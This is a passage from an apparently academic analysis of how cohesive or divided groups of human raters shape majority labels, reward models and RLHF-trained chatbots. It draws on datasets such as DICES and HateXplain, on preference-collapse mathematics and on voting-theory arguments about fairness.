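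The simulation is slightly biased towards finding differences for cohesive groups, because a divided group's panels are less consistent. Suppose panels of other raters flag an image 20% of the time. If a group's own panels flag it 65% of the time, only the group flags it in 52% of repetitions, and the image stays in the results. If the group's panels flag it 60% of the time, only the group flags it in 48% of repetitions, and the image is dropped.

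A bigger limitation is that the simulation replaces all five panel members, so it shows what a panel of only Black raters would decide. If a group makes up a fifth of the pool, a mixed panel of five has one member of that group on average, and only about a quarter of panels have two or more. The group might therefore rarely change the result, even if it would reach a different verdict by itself. The panels also averaged scores, which gives a very strong reaction more weight than a majority vote would.

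### Disagreements on small panels

Some studies show that raters disagree systematically but not which group's judgements the majority label follows. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) reanalysed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Workers disagreed about 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Merging those two labels would remove all 405 disagreements.

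The workers who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between offence and hatred in different places, so carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for these splits. Muhumuza and colleagues could compare what the workers had noticed because the workers had also marked the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the words that both workers marked made up at least half of all the words that either marked. Some pairs marked exactly the same words.

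The figure of 42.6% is less striking than it first seems, because three pairs of labels can conflict and an even spread would put up to a third of the disagreements on each. The significance test reported with the figure checked whether workers disagreed more about posts with some final labels than with others, not how disagreements were spread across the pairs. Workers disagreed on 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones.

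When three raters label a post, every 2–1 split overrules one of them. HateXplain has no demographic information, so nobody can say whether the overruled workers tended to belong to particular groups. But it does identify individual workers, 106 of whom labelled at least 50 training posts each. A researcher could still look for sets of workers who usually agree and check how often they outvote the rest.

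Even full demographic information would not explain every split on a small panel. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied polarization, where votes cluster around separate answers. Their score divides the height of the second peak in the votes by the height of the main peak. If three of five raters give a comment a 5 and two give it a 1, the score is 2/3. If the votes have a single peak, the score is 0.

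Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then searched each comment's raters for any subset of three or more people whose votes had a single peak. If there was none, they concluded that the polarization didn't fit any grouping of those raters, known or unknown, and called it inherent. Votes of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 are an example, because any three of them leave a gap on the scale. They found inherent polarization in two datasets of online comments with about five raters per comment, and suggest that some relevant groups may have had too few members on these small panels. When a comment's polarization is inherent, no three of its raters were even loosely united, so a cohesive group of that size could not have decided the label.

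The finding of no inherent polarization in DICES was mathematically guaranteed because the raters had only three possible answers. Any five votes on three answers always include three with a single peak. If no answer has three votes, the split must be 2–2–1, and two votes for one answer plus one for its neighbour form a single peak. The contrast with the comment datasets therefore does not show whether the DICES raters fell into recognisable groups.

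Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also propose a score for how much a group contributes to polarization, but their explanation of it contradicts their formula. By the formula, a positive score means that the group's own votes are more polarized than those of random groups, but they explain it as disagreement with other people. Going by the formula, Asian raters in DICES-350 were somewhat more divided than random groups (0.066) and Black raters somewhat less (−0.043), at least on the question about bias that the analysis used. This roughly matches the agreement within these groups reported earlier.

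Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 raters per item are enough to attribute polarization to groups reliably, several times as many as most projects use. They also advise against pooling votes from different items. If men find only the first of two comments toxic and women find only the second toxic, the two groups can have identical totals even though they disagreed on both comments.

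### A test that would isolate cohesion

None of these studies separates cohesion from both group size and a preference for one label. A fairly simple test could do so with a dataset such as DICES-350, in which everyone rated everything and the individual votes are public:

1. Work out the final label of each conversation from all 104 votes.
2. Remove one group's votes, work out the labels again, and count how many changed.
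3. Repeat this for several thousand random groups of the same size.
4. Among random groups with a similar preference for "safe", check whether those with a larger plurality size changed more labels.

Suppose a conversation has 54 votes for "safe" and 50 for "unsafe", and nine of the raters are White men. If the nine voted 8–1 for "safe", the other raters favoured "unsafe" by 49 to 46, so removing the nine changes the label. If the nine voted 5–4 for "safe", the others favoured "safe" by 49 to 46, and the label stays the same. With two labels, removing a group can change the label only if most of its members voted for the winning label, because otherwise removing them doesn't reduce that label's lead.

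A researcher could also reverse the group's votes, swapping "safe" and "unsafe", which moves the margin twice as far as removing them. Reversal is a closer test of whether the group was decisive, because it shows what the result would have been had the group voted the other way. Removal instead measures how much the group's votes contributed to the actual result.

Comparisons between groups of raters need random groups of the same size, because size alone can make one group look more accurate. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared experts and junior raters who judged the quality of research pitches. After unreliable raters were removed, the junior panel's majority vote was right 40.8% of the time and the experts' 39.7%. When the researchers repeatedly drew junior panels of the same size as the expert panel, the junior average fell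 to 36.1%.

Comparing random groups with one another in the last step also lets the researcher vary cohesion while keeping size fixed and the preference for "safe" nearly constant. DICES has only nine White men, but there are trillions of ways to choose nine of its 104 raters, and some of these groups will be much more cohesive than others. The comparison should also include voting agreement, since a group may have a large plurality size simply because its members follow the general opinion. If the theory of two-option votes is right, cohesion should matter mainly on conversations where the other raters are almost evenly split.

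The alphas in DICES imply that the share of "safe" votes varied between conversations with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If that variation is bell-shaped, a rough estimate is that the raters outside a group of nine favoured "unsafe" by fewer than six votes on about 17 of the 350 conversations. White men, with an average lead of six, could have changed these labels to "safe". Multiracial men, with an average lead of 3.4, could have changed about ten. Both counts are the most favourable cases, because they assume that each group favoured "safe" every time. A difference of seven labels between two groups could easily be due to chance. The comparison across thousands of random groups would be more informative, although these groups would overlap and all come from the same 104 people.

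Researchers already remove votes to check other kinds of results. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2026 study of whether people think a statement follows from a text or an image, removed one vote from each of 225 items and, separately, the votes of annotators who had also written the study. The amount of disagreement was stable, but the checks did not cover which labels won.

The test would also need a version for ordinary panels. About 24% of three-person panels drawn at random from the 104 raters would include at least one of the nine White men, but only about 2% would include two or more. Removing one person from a panel of three can leave a tie, so it would be better to replace each member of the group with a random rater from outside the group and see how often the label changes.

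## From majority labels to model behaviour

A rater group that decides majority labels affects a trained model only if the effect of those labels lasts through training. Developers discard some of the group's votes when they keep one label per item, and later training can weaken or strengthen the effect of the rest.

### What a single label teaches

Suppose 55 of 100 raters call a reply safe. A developer who keeps only the majority label trains a classifier on "safe", as if all 100 had agreed. Training lowers a loss, which for a "safe" label is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to "safe". This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. If the developer trained on all 100 votes instead, the average loss would be −(0.55 ln p + 0.45 ln(1 − p)), which is lowest when p is 0.55.

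With majority labels, a group's agreement either reverses what the classifier learns or has no effect. If ten raters switch to "safe" and raise its total from 45 votes to 55, the majority label changes to "safe". If they raise the total from 55 to 65, training doesn't change. With individual votes, the target would rise by ten percentage points in both cases.

A classifier can recover part of the margin from similar items. Suppose 55% of a large pool would call each of 1,000 similar replies safe. If three random raters label each reply, the majority labels will be about 575 "safe" and 425 "unsafe", and a classifier that can't tell the replies apart will learn that each has about a 57% probability of being labelled safe. With random panels of 101 raters, it would learn about 84%, so larger panels hide more of the division. But in either case, a filter that blocks only replies it rates as more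 likely unsafe than safe would let all 1,000 through.

Practice varies for preference data, where raters choose between replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that many prominent projects reduce raters' choices to a majority preference before training and treat the rest as noise. But when only one rater judges each comparison, there is no majority to compute, and every rater's choice goes into training.

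### How a reward model counts every vote

Developers often use these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They first fit a reward model to the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to produce replies that earn high rewards. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one reply:

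P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's reward is one point higher, it is 73%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. With only two replies and plenty of data, the best-fitting difference is:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

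Suppose 30% of raters always prefer A and the other 70% are evenly split. A gets 30% + 35% = 65% of the comparisons, and its reward advantage is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If the first group had split 60–40 in favour of A, A would have got 53% of the comparisons and an advantage of 0.12. Each additional vote for A increases its advantage, even if the vote doesn't change the winner.

The reward model has no information about who cast the votes. It would learn the same advantage of 0.62 if every rater had a 65% chance of preferring A. As with random panels, a cohesive group gains only by shifting the pool's average.

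Taking a majority vote first would enlarge the gap. If five random raters judged each comparison and the developer kept only the majority's choice, A would win 76% of the time and its reward advantage would be 1.18. If the developer used the majority vote of the whole pool, A would win every time, and the gap would grow until something else in training stopped it.

### How optimisation restores winner-take-all

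A chatbot trained only to earn the highest reward would always give reply A, however small A's advantage. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers depart from those of the original model. A coefficient, β, sets its strength. If training runs to its ideal end point, the chatbot's odds of choosing A over B are:

trained odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

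The starting odds are those of the original model. The raters' odds are the share choosing A divided by the share choosing B, so a 65% to 35% split gives odds of 1.86. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, the trained model gives A 65% of the time, the same share as the raters. If β is 0.1, the formula raises 1.86 to the tenth power, which is about 488, and the model gives A about 99.8% of the time.

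*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a version of this formula and reports that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters share a preference, a model trained at β = 0.1 follows it 99.9999% of the time. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

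The formula also shows when cohesion matters. In the table below, the group is always 30% of raters, while the votes of the other 70% vary. The table shows how often the trained model chooses A, assuming equal starting odds, when the group always prefers A and when it prefers A by 60% to 40%.

| Chance that each of the others prefers A | β = 1, group united | β = 1, group split 60–40 | β = 0.1, group united | β = 0.1, group split 60–40 |
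|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 65% | 53% | 99.8% | 77% |
| 40% | 58% | 46% | 96% | 17% |
| 30% | 51% | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 20% | 44% | 32% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 37% | 25% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1, the group's unity adds 12 percentage points regardless of what the other raters think. At β = 0.1, it adds about 79 points when the other raters lean slightly against A, and almost nothing when they clearly favour or oppose it. Votes between two labels showed the same pattern, so a developer can get a result close to a majority vote without ever taking one.

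These figures describe the end point of ideal training, which real projects may not reach. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that stopping training early can reduce the distortion, although it does not change the end point.

Exaggerating the majority can also be useful. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of this may have been random error. If so, a low β removes noise much as a majority vote does. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty in two so a developer can control the variety of the answers separately from their closeness to the original model. It can in theory match the raters' proportions exactly, but in practice it worked best between exact proportions and standard training. So it's hard to say how much of the exaggeration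 is a defect without knowing why raters disagree.

### When minority preferences disappear

Xiao and colleagues coined the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% the other. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the first reply every time. A penalty softens this, but at the strengths developers use, the model still favours the first reply more than raters do. By the formula above, a 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01.

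Collapse can also come from the original model. In the 65–35 example, suppose the original model gave A only 10% of the time, so that its starting odds were 1 to 9. At β = 1, the trained model would give A only 17% of the time, even though 65% of raters preferred it, because a strong penalty preserves the original model's leaning. At β = 0.1, the weaker penalty would magnify the raters' majority, and the trained model would give A 98% of the time. The trained model reproduces the raters' proportions only when the starting odds are equal and β is 1. If the original model never gives a reply, no finite reward can make the trained model give it.

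Equal starting odds seem to be rare. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the original model's relative probability for one reply in a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces of text, so a long reply usually has a far lower probability than a short one, whatever its content.

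Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory makes the chatbot match the reward model's proportions. The first version made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish because the bonus also rewarded variety among meaningless replies. A corrected version limited the bonus to replies that were reasonably likely under the original model. It lowered the mismatch score between chatbot and reward model, where 0 is a perfect match, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

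This experiment provides little evidence about particular groups of raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that collapse disproportionately affects groups underrepresented in the data, but their experiments compared chatbots with reward models, not groups of people. The mathematics only implies that collapse works against the less popular preference. This harms a group if its members usually hold that preference, and a large but divided group may also include many people who hold it.

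### Choosing among more than two replies

With three or more replies, the reward model has to use the same reward for a reply in every comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model then ranks replies in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. In their version, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any reward.

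Halpern and colleagues explain why in a short proof. At the best fit, no change to a reply's reward would improve the predictions. This is true only when the model's predicted win rate for that reply, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reply that raters prefer most often on average must get the highest reward, even if another reply beats it head to head.

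Suppose 55% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so its average win rate is 55%. B wins 45% of the time against A but 100% against C, so its average is 72.5%. Pooled training therefore ranks B first, and the best-fitting reward for B is about 0.53 higher than for A. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the trained model would give B about 200 times as often as A. Without C, it would have given A about 88% of the time.

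Here the 45% group gets its first choice over the 55% group, which could not happen in a straight vote between A and B. Both groups are completely cohesive, so agreement about the top choice does not explain the result. B wins because the majority prefers it to C, while the minority ranks A last. A group's influence on pooled training can therefore depend on how its members rank replies that are neither group's first choice.

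If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, A ranks highest. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on such majority preferences follows a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks replies by how many of these pairwise majority votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. In this example, majority labels therefore favour the larger united group, whereas individual votes favour the smaller one.

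The choice of replies to compare can also change the result. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), two equally large groups of users disagree about three replies. Raising the third reply's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order in which DPO ranks the other two. Adding near-copies of a reply has a similar effect, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the three-reply example, adding several paraphrases of C would raise B's average further, because everyone prefers B to all of them. Language models easily produce such paraphrases, so the mix of replies may depend more on how the developer sampled them than on what anyone wants.

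The Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a case where DPO prefers medium-length summaries that no type of user strongly favours. A cohesive group's unusual favourite may lose to such a compromise.

None of these rules measures how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and learns from users' comparisons. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the money. If low-income students were 20% of users, they could all prefer answers that mention the grant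 and still be outvoted in nearly every such comparison.

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) treat RLHF as one of several machine learning methods that apply a voting rule even when their designers intend to stay neutral. The developer's decisions about sampling, majority votes and β determine which rule RLHF applies.

### Who moves the trained model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to trace a trained model's behaviour back to individual raters. It describes each reply by a list of features, such as how detailed or cautious it is, and each person by how much they value each feature. A model's impact is how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver than random choices between replies would. To calculate a person's benefit from the model, the paper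 multiplies the value they place on each feature by the model's impact on that feature, then adds up the results.

They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same impact as a lottery that picks one of each question's raters at random and follows that person's choice. This holds if the questions are equally common in training and use, and the model chooses replies with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. The second condition is met with equal starting odds and a β of 1, the case in which the model chose A 65% of the time. The model no longer matches the lottery under stronger optimisation.

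If each rater has the same share of the judgements on every question, the trained model's impact is the average of the impacts that each rater would have alone, weighted by those shares. Raters with stronger preferences influence the model more because they choose more consistently. In a single comparison, a rater who picks A 95% of the time is 45 percentage points from an even split, while one who picks it 60% of the time is only 10 points away, so the first moves the average further if their shares are equal. Raters can therefore gain influence by exaggerating their preferences.

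In Wojtowicz and colleagues' average, a group's contribution is its share of the judgements multiplied by its members' average impact. This implies that a group's cohesion affects its contribution, although they do not study cohesion. If the members want opposite things, their impacts cancel, just as a divided group's votes do.

A second formula gives the effect of slightly increasing the weight of one rater's answers to one question. The effect on people's total benefit is the product of two terms:

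(rater's probability of choosing A − model's probability of choosing A) × (sensitivity of the total benefit to the question)

Because of the first term, giving a rater more weight changes nothing if the model already chooses A as often as that rater does. When the model chooses A 65% of the time, the difference is +0.35 for a rater who always prefers A and −0.65 for one who always prefers B. Training ends when the pulls towards A and B are equal, which in the earlier example happens at 65%. The united 30% of raters pull towards A with a total of 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. The other 70%, who are evenly split, pull towards B by an average of 0.15 each, for a total of 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105.

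A cohesive group that shares the prevailing view therefore adds little. If the model chooses A 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.1 for another supporter of A, but 0.9 for an opponent. But when β is small, even a large pull from opponents may barely change the model's answers, as the bottom rows of the table show.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine how preference dispersion, the extent to which people's values differ from the average, affects the outcome. They prove that the lottery's loss of total benefit, compared with the best possible model, cannot exceed a limit proportional to this dispersion. They then calculated the loss for four sets of human choices, giving each person an equal chance of selection:

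| Choices | Average majority margin | Loss of total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Which AI reply is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an accident | 41 points | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a 66-point margin means an 83–17 split. The loss was larger where people were more divided. The AI replies came from the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, and the analysis covered 2,387 of its raters. Some of these raters would have been worse off under the pooled model than if it had chosen replies at random.

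This dispersion is measured across the whole population, so it differs from a group's cohesion. Take 100 people, 50 who prefer A and 50 who prefer B. Sorting them into two groups by preference makes both groups perfectly cohesive, while sorting them at random leaves both divided. The dispersion is the same either way, and so is the model trained on their choices. The analysis relies on fitted preferences and assumes that a fixed list of features captures what people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not train a language model to check the predictions.

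### Which raters models agree with

Some studies compare existing models with groups of raters. In an early example, *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o judge the 350 DICES conversations. GPT-4 did best. Its ratings correlated at 0.61 with the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe. Even when reduced to "safe" or "unsafe", its ratings tracked that share better than those of about four fifths of the individual raters.

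GPT-4 did not agree detectably more with any of the ten groups defined by race and gender. In a permutation test by Movva and colleagues, every group's correlation with GPT-4 fell within the range expected by chance, including that of White men, the most cohesive group in the DICES votes. But the ranges were wide, and the researchers conclude that the dataset is too small to settle the question.

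Raters' agreement with GPT-4 varied about as much within demographic groups as it did across the whole pool. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 overall, 0.075 among Latina women and 0.132 among Asian men. Race and gender were therefore weak predictors of how closely a given rater would agree with the model. GPT-4 also could not predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe.

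Cohesion can distort comparisons of how closely a model matches different rater groups. When a group's members agree about which conversations are unsafe, random differences between them affect the group's average less, and a steadier average usually correlates better with anything related to it. A model could therefore seem closer to a cohesive group without being closer to its typical member.

GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on topics such as health or relationships. GPT-4 called another 21 conversations unsafe that most raters considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased statement or failed to condemn one by the user. These patterns suggest that GPT-4 and the raters had different standards for what a chatbot should do, but they don't show where GPT-4's standards came from.

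*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) is a newer study that compares models with a much larger set of raters. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and compared rater groups using the offensiveness ratings in D3.

They gave each rater a profile of three numbers summarising how far the rater's labels departed from the model's predictions. They gave the model a similar profile, the "ghost annotator", based only on items where its label matched no human label. They then found the quarter of raters whose profiles were closest to the model's and checked how many members of each group were in it. A typical group would have about 25% of its members in that quarter.

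Of the ten groups Lai and colleagues compared, the largest was men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, with 169 raters. When the models' profiles came from three other datasets, these men had the lowest share of any group for all four models, with only 21–22% among the quarter of raters closest to the model. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, 28–29%. Lai and colleagues infer that recruiting more raters from a group is not enough to make models agree with it. They suggest that the cause is pretraining, the first stage of training, because the large collections of text used in it may contain too little from Sub-Saharan Africa.

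The evidence for this pattern is weaker than its consistency suggests. In a group of 169, the observed share is about 36 people and a typical share would be about 42, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The results for different models and datasets all involve the same raters, so they do not confirm the pattern independently. The pattern also varied by model when the models' profiles came from D3 itself. The share of young Sub-Saharan men in the closest quarter ranged from 13% for the smallest Llama model to 27% for the largest, where it was the second highest of the ten groups.

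The study also could not test whether a group's labels influence a model, because Lai and colleagues prompted finished models and did not train them on these labels. The size of a group in D3 therefore could not affect the results. All four models had already been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pretraining from that of other people's feedback. The suggestion about pretraining is still plausible, because the starting odds affect the outcome of RLHF at any finite β. A group could determine many labels and still change the model's behaviour little if the original model strongly favoured the opposite answers.

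No study cited here has varied a group's cohesion and measured the resulting model. An experiment could do this by extending the test on random groups of DICES raters. Researchers would keep the other raters' votes fixed and add the votes of different groups, matched in size and overall preference for "safe" but differing in plurality size. They would then train copies of the same model on each set of votes, once with majority labels and once with individual votes, and compare the copies on new items.

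If the calculations above are right, the copies trained on majority labels should differ mainly on items like those that closely divided the other raters. The copies trained on individual votes should differ by smaller amounts over a wider range of items, unless strong optimisation follows. The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, since two runs on identical labels can produce different models. They would probably also need more conversations than DICES-350 has, since few of its votes were close enough for nine raters to change the label.

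## Whether an internally divided group is treated unfairly

A divided group contributes fewer net votes than an equally large cohesive one. Someone could object to this on the divided group's behalf as follows:

1. Labels should reflect each rater group in proportion to its size.
2. Majority voting gives cohesive groups more than their proportional share and divided groups less.
3. Majority voting therefore treats divided groups unfairly.

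The argument that an internally divided group is treated unfairly is weaker than it looks, partly because a proportional share is hard to define and because groups with the same low cohesion can have very different grounds for complaint.

### What a proportional share would be

Voting theorists have defined a group's proportional share of a series of decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, start with a case in which a fixed 51% of voters always agree and so decide everything under majority vote. By their basic standard, a group that makes up 20% of voters and agrees every time should approve of at least 20% of the decisions. A stronger standard also covers groups that agree only some of the time. If 20% of raters agree on half of 1,000 items, they should get 20% of that half, or 100 labels, compared with 200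 if they agree on every item.

A group's share therefore depends on how much its members agree as well as on its size, contrary to the argument's first premise. This is reasonable, because when half of a group wants "safe" and half wants "unsafe", no label can satisfy the whole group. But the standard also protects any set of voters who agree, whether or not anyone has identified them as a group. If the 20% consist of two equal factions that never agree with each other, but whose own members always agree, each faction should still get 100 of the 1,000 labels.

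It's less clear when a label counts as satisfying a group. In one version of the standard, a single member's approval is enough, so a group that splits on a two-option item always passes because some of its members get the label they chose. Chandak and colleagues show how little this version guarantees with an example in which two of four voters always share an acceptable option and should get four of eight decisions. The standard would be met even if each of them approved of only two decisions, because the pair's approvals add up to four. A stricter version requires at least one member to approve of all four, but it still guarantees nothing to the other members. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (2024) gives an example of two allies, one of whom is guaranteed six of nine decisions while the other has no individual guarantee.

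Whether the second premise holds depends on what we count. An evenly divided group has no influence on the result, so measured by influence it gets less than its share. But half its members match the label on every two-option item, so its average member matches 50% of the labels. A fully cohesive group with 20% of the raters is entitled to only 20% under the standard, so by this count the divided group does rather well. However, the average could be 50% even if some members always match the label and others never do.

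### Whether cohesion gives each member more power

Another objection is that votes belong to individuals. Each rater has one vote, and it counts the same whether or not other raters of the same race or age agree with it.

Political philosophers have debated a similar question about minorities that always lose. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. The black voters clearly have grounds for complaint. They never get what they want, the resulting policies oppress them, and as a group they have less power than the white voters. But Ingham and Kolodny doubt that an individual black voter has less voting power than an individual white voter, since no single voter of either race could change the result.

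Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that majority rule does not account for "the power of numbers". On this view, people gain power when many others are disposed to vote as they do, even without controlling them. Political equality may then require unequal voting rules, such as those of a federal system, to protect persistent minorities. By the same reasoning, a rater in a large cohesive group might have more power than a rater in a divided one.

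Ingham and Kolodny reply that we should measure a person's power by changing that person's vote and keeping everyone else's the same. Abizadeh's conclusion requires us to suppose that whatever changed one person's vote would also have changed the allies' votes. Ingham and Kolodny illustrate the problem with a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. If we assume that the forecast would have been different had he not prayed, we will conclude that his prayers bring rain.

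Ingham and Kolodny also describe five voters, of whom voter 1 always opposes voters 4 and 5. Suppose voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 in 30% of votes and with voters 4 and 5 in the rest. Voter 1 loses 70% of the time, but she wins the other 30% by 3 to 2, so her vote is decisive in those cases. Voter 5 wins 70% of the time but is never decisive, because he wins by 4 to 1 and, when he loses, switching sides would only enlarge the majority. Abizadeh's own measure gives partial credit for votes on the winning side that weren't needed. Even by that measure, Ingham and Kolodny calculate that voter 1 has more power than voter 5 if voters 2 and 3 join her more than about 13% of the time.

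If having likely allies counted as power, people could also create an inequality just by changing how they think. Ingham and Kolodny give the example of three people who always vote alike until one begins to decide independently. On a measure that counts allies, he now has less power than the other two, although nobody has taken anything from him. A rater group whose members began to judge for themselves would lose power in the same way, and it would be odd to call that unfair.

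The claim that divided groups are treated unfairly therefore can't be based on unequal votes. It could still be based on how the labels affect people, as two of the black voters' complaints are. Most of those people are not raters. A safety filter trained on the labels affects everyone who uses the chatbot, including many members of the group who never rated anything.

### What the targets of a statement may know

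Counting every rater equally may also produce worse labels if some raters know more about a particular harm. *When the Majority is Wrong* argues that when a statement may demean a group that makes up a small minority of the raters, members of that group are typically well placed to judge it, because the harm would fall on them and they are likely to have the most relevant experience. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos mention coded language that most raters miss but members of the targeted group recognise. If only one of five raters understands such a phrase and votes "unsafe", the other four can outvote that rater.

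This problem has more to do with the group's size than with its cohesion. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, only 8% of random five-person panels will include two or more of its members, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from the group.

To estimate what members of the targeted group would say, *When the Majority is Wrong* used comments that were each rated for offensiveness by five people on a five-point scale. One model predicted which group a comment targeted. Another predicted each person's rating from the text, the person's demographics and a short survey about online experiences. The second model's predictions of the targeted members' average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Identifying the target was harder, and in a check of 100 comments, the first model's answer was exactly right for 58% and at least partly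 right for 81%.

These results show that the views of targeted people are partly predictable, which could help a developer find comments that need another look. They don't show who was right when those people disagreed with the majority. Concluding that the targeted people were right depends on the argument from experience, which is more convincing for a coded insult than for a comment that everyone understands but judges differently.

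The study also treats disagreement within the targeted group as useful information. Its model predicted how much members would disagree, and the paper suggests that comments that divide them may need particular care. If half the members of a targeted group find a comment demeaning, it deserves a closer look even though their votes cancel out.

### Three groups with the same low agreement

Whether a divided group loses anything depends on why it is divided. Imagine a pool of 100 raters, 20 of whom belong to one demographic group. They judge 100 contested replies, and on every reply the group splits 10–10. This could happen in at least three ways:

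- **Random answers.** The ten members who say "unsafe" are a different ten each time, with no pattern.
- **Factions with allies.** The group has two fixed factions of ten, which always oppose each other. The 80 outsiders also fall into two camps of about equal size, and each faction votes with one of them.
- **Isolated factions.** One faction objects only to the 50 replies that mock its members' religion, and the other objects only to the 50 that use an insult for its members' ancestry. All the outsiders call every reply safe.

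| Group | Plurality size | Alpha | Labels each member matches | "Unsafe" votes that match the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.5 | −0.05 | about 50 | about half |
| Factions with allies | 0.5 | −0.05 | about 50 | about half |
| Isolated factions | 0.5 | −0.05 | 50 | none |

The first row assumes that outsiders call about half the replies unsafe. Neither the usual measures of agreement nor the number of labels that members match can distinguish these groups. Members who answer at random lose nothing when their votes cancel, because they expressed no view that a label could have reflected. When both factions have allies among the outsiders, each view wins about half the time. If one camp were larger, the faction in the smaller camp would keep losing, along with the outsiders who voted with it. They could all complain that their shared opinion lost, but that complaint has nothing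 to do with belonging to a divided demographic group.

Only the isolated factions clearly lose representation. Each member's votes match the labels on 50 replies, all of which the member found harmless, while every objection from either faction fails by 90 votes to 10 because nobody else in the pool raises it.

Even the proportionality standard can miss this. Each faction makes up 10% of the pool and is fully united, so under the standard it should get at least 10 of the 100 labels, and it already gets 50. If we apply the standard only to the 50 replies that a faction objects to, the faction should get five labels but gets none. The standard counts every item equally, so a developer who wanted to protect such factions would have to decide which items matter most to them.

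Any particular label may still be right. When 90 of 100 people consider a reply safe, "safe" is a sensible summary of their opinions. The complaint is that a lasting concern never affects any label in the whole series.

### What the index shows about multiracial raters

A Group Association Index below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret low values as a sign that a group contains subgroups that agree more with outsiders. Such subgroups would be the factions with allies, but the index can't confirm that they exist.

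Suppose we add 100 easy replies, half safe and half unsafe, on which the entire pool agrees. All three imaginary groups now have an alpha of about 0.47 and a chance-corrected agreement with outsiders of about 0.50, so each has an index of about 0.95. The index is just below 1 because, on a contested reply, a member agrees with 9 of the other 19 members but with half the outsiders. We cannot tell from the index whether a group has factions or whether those factions have allies.

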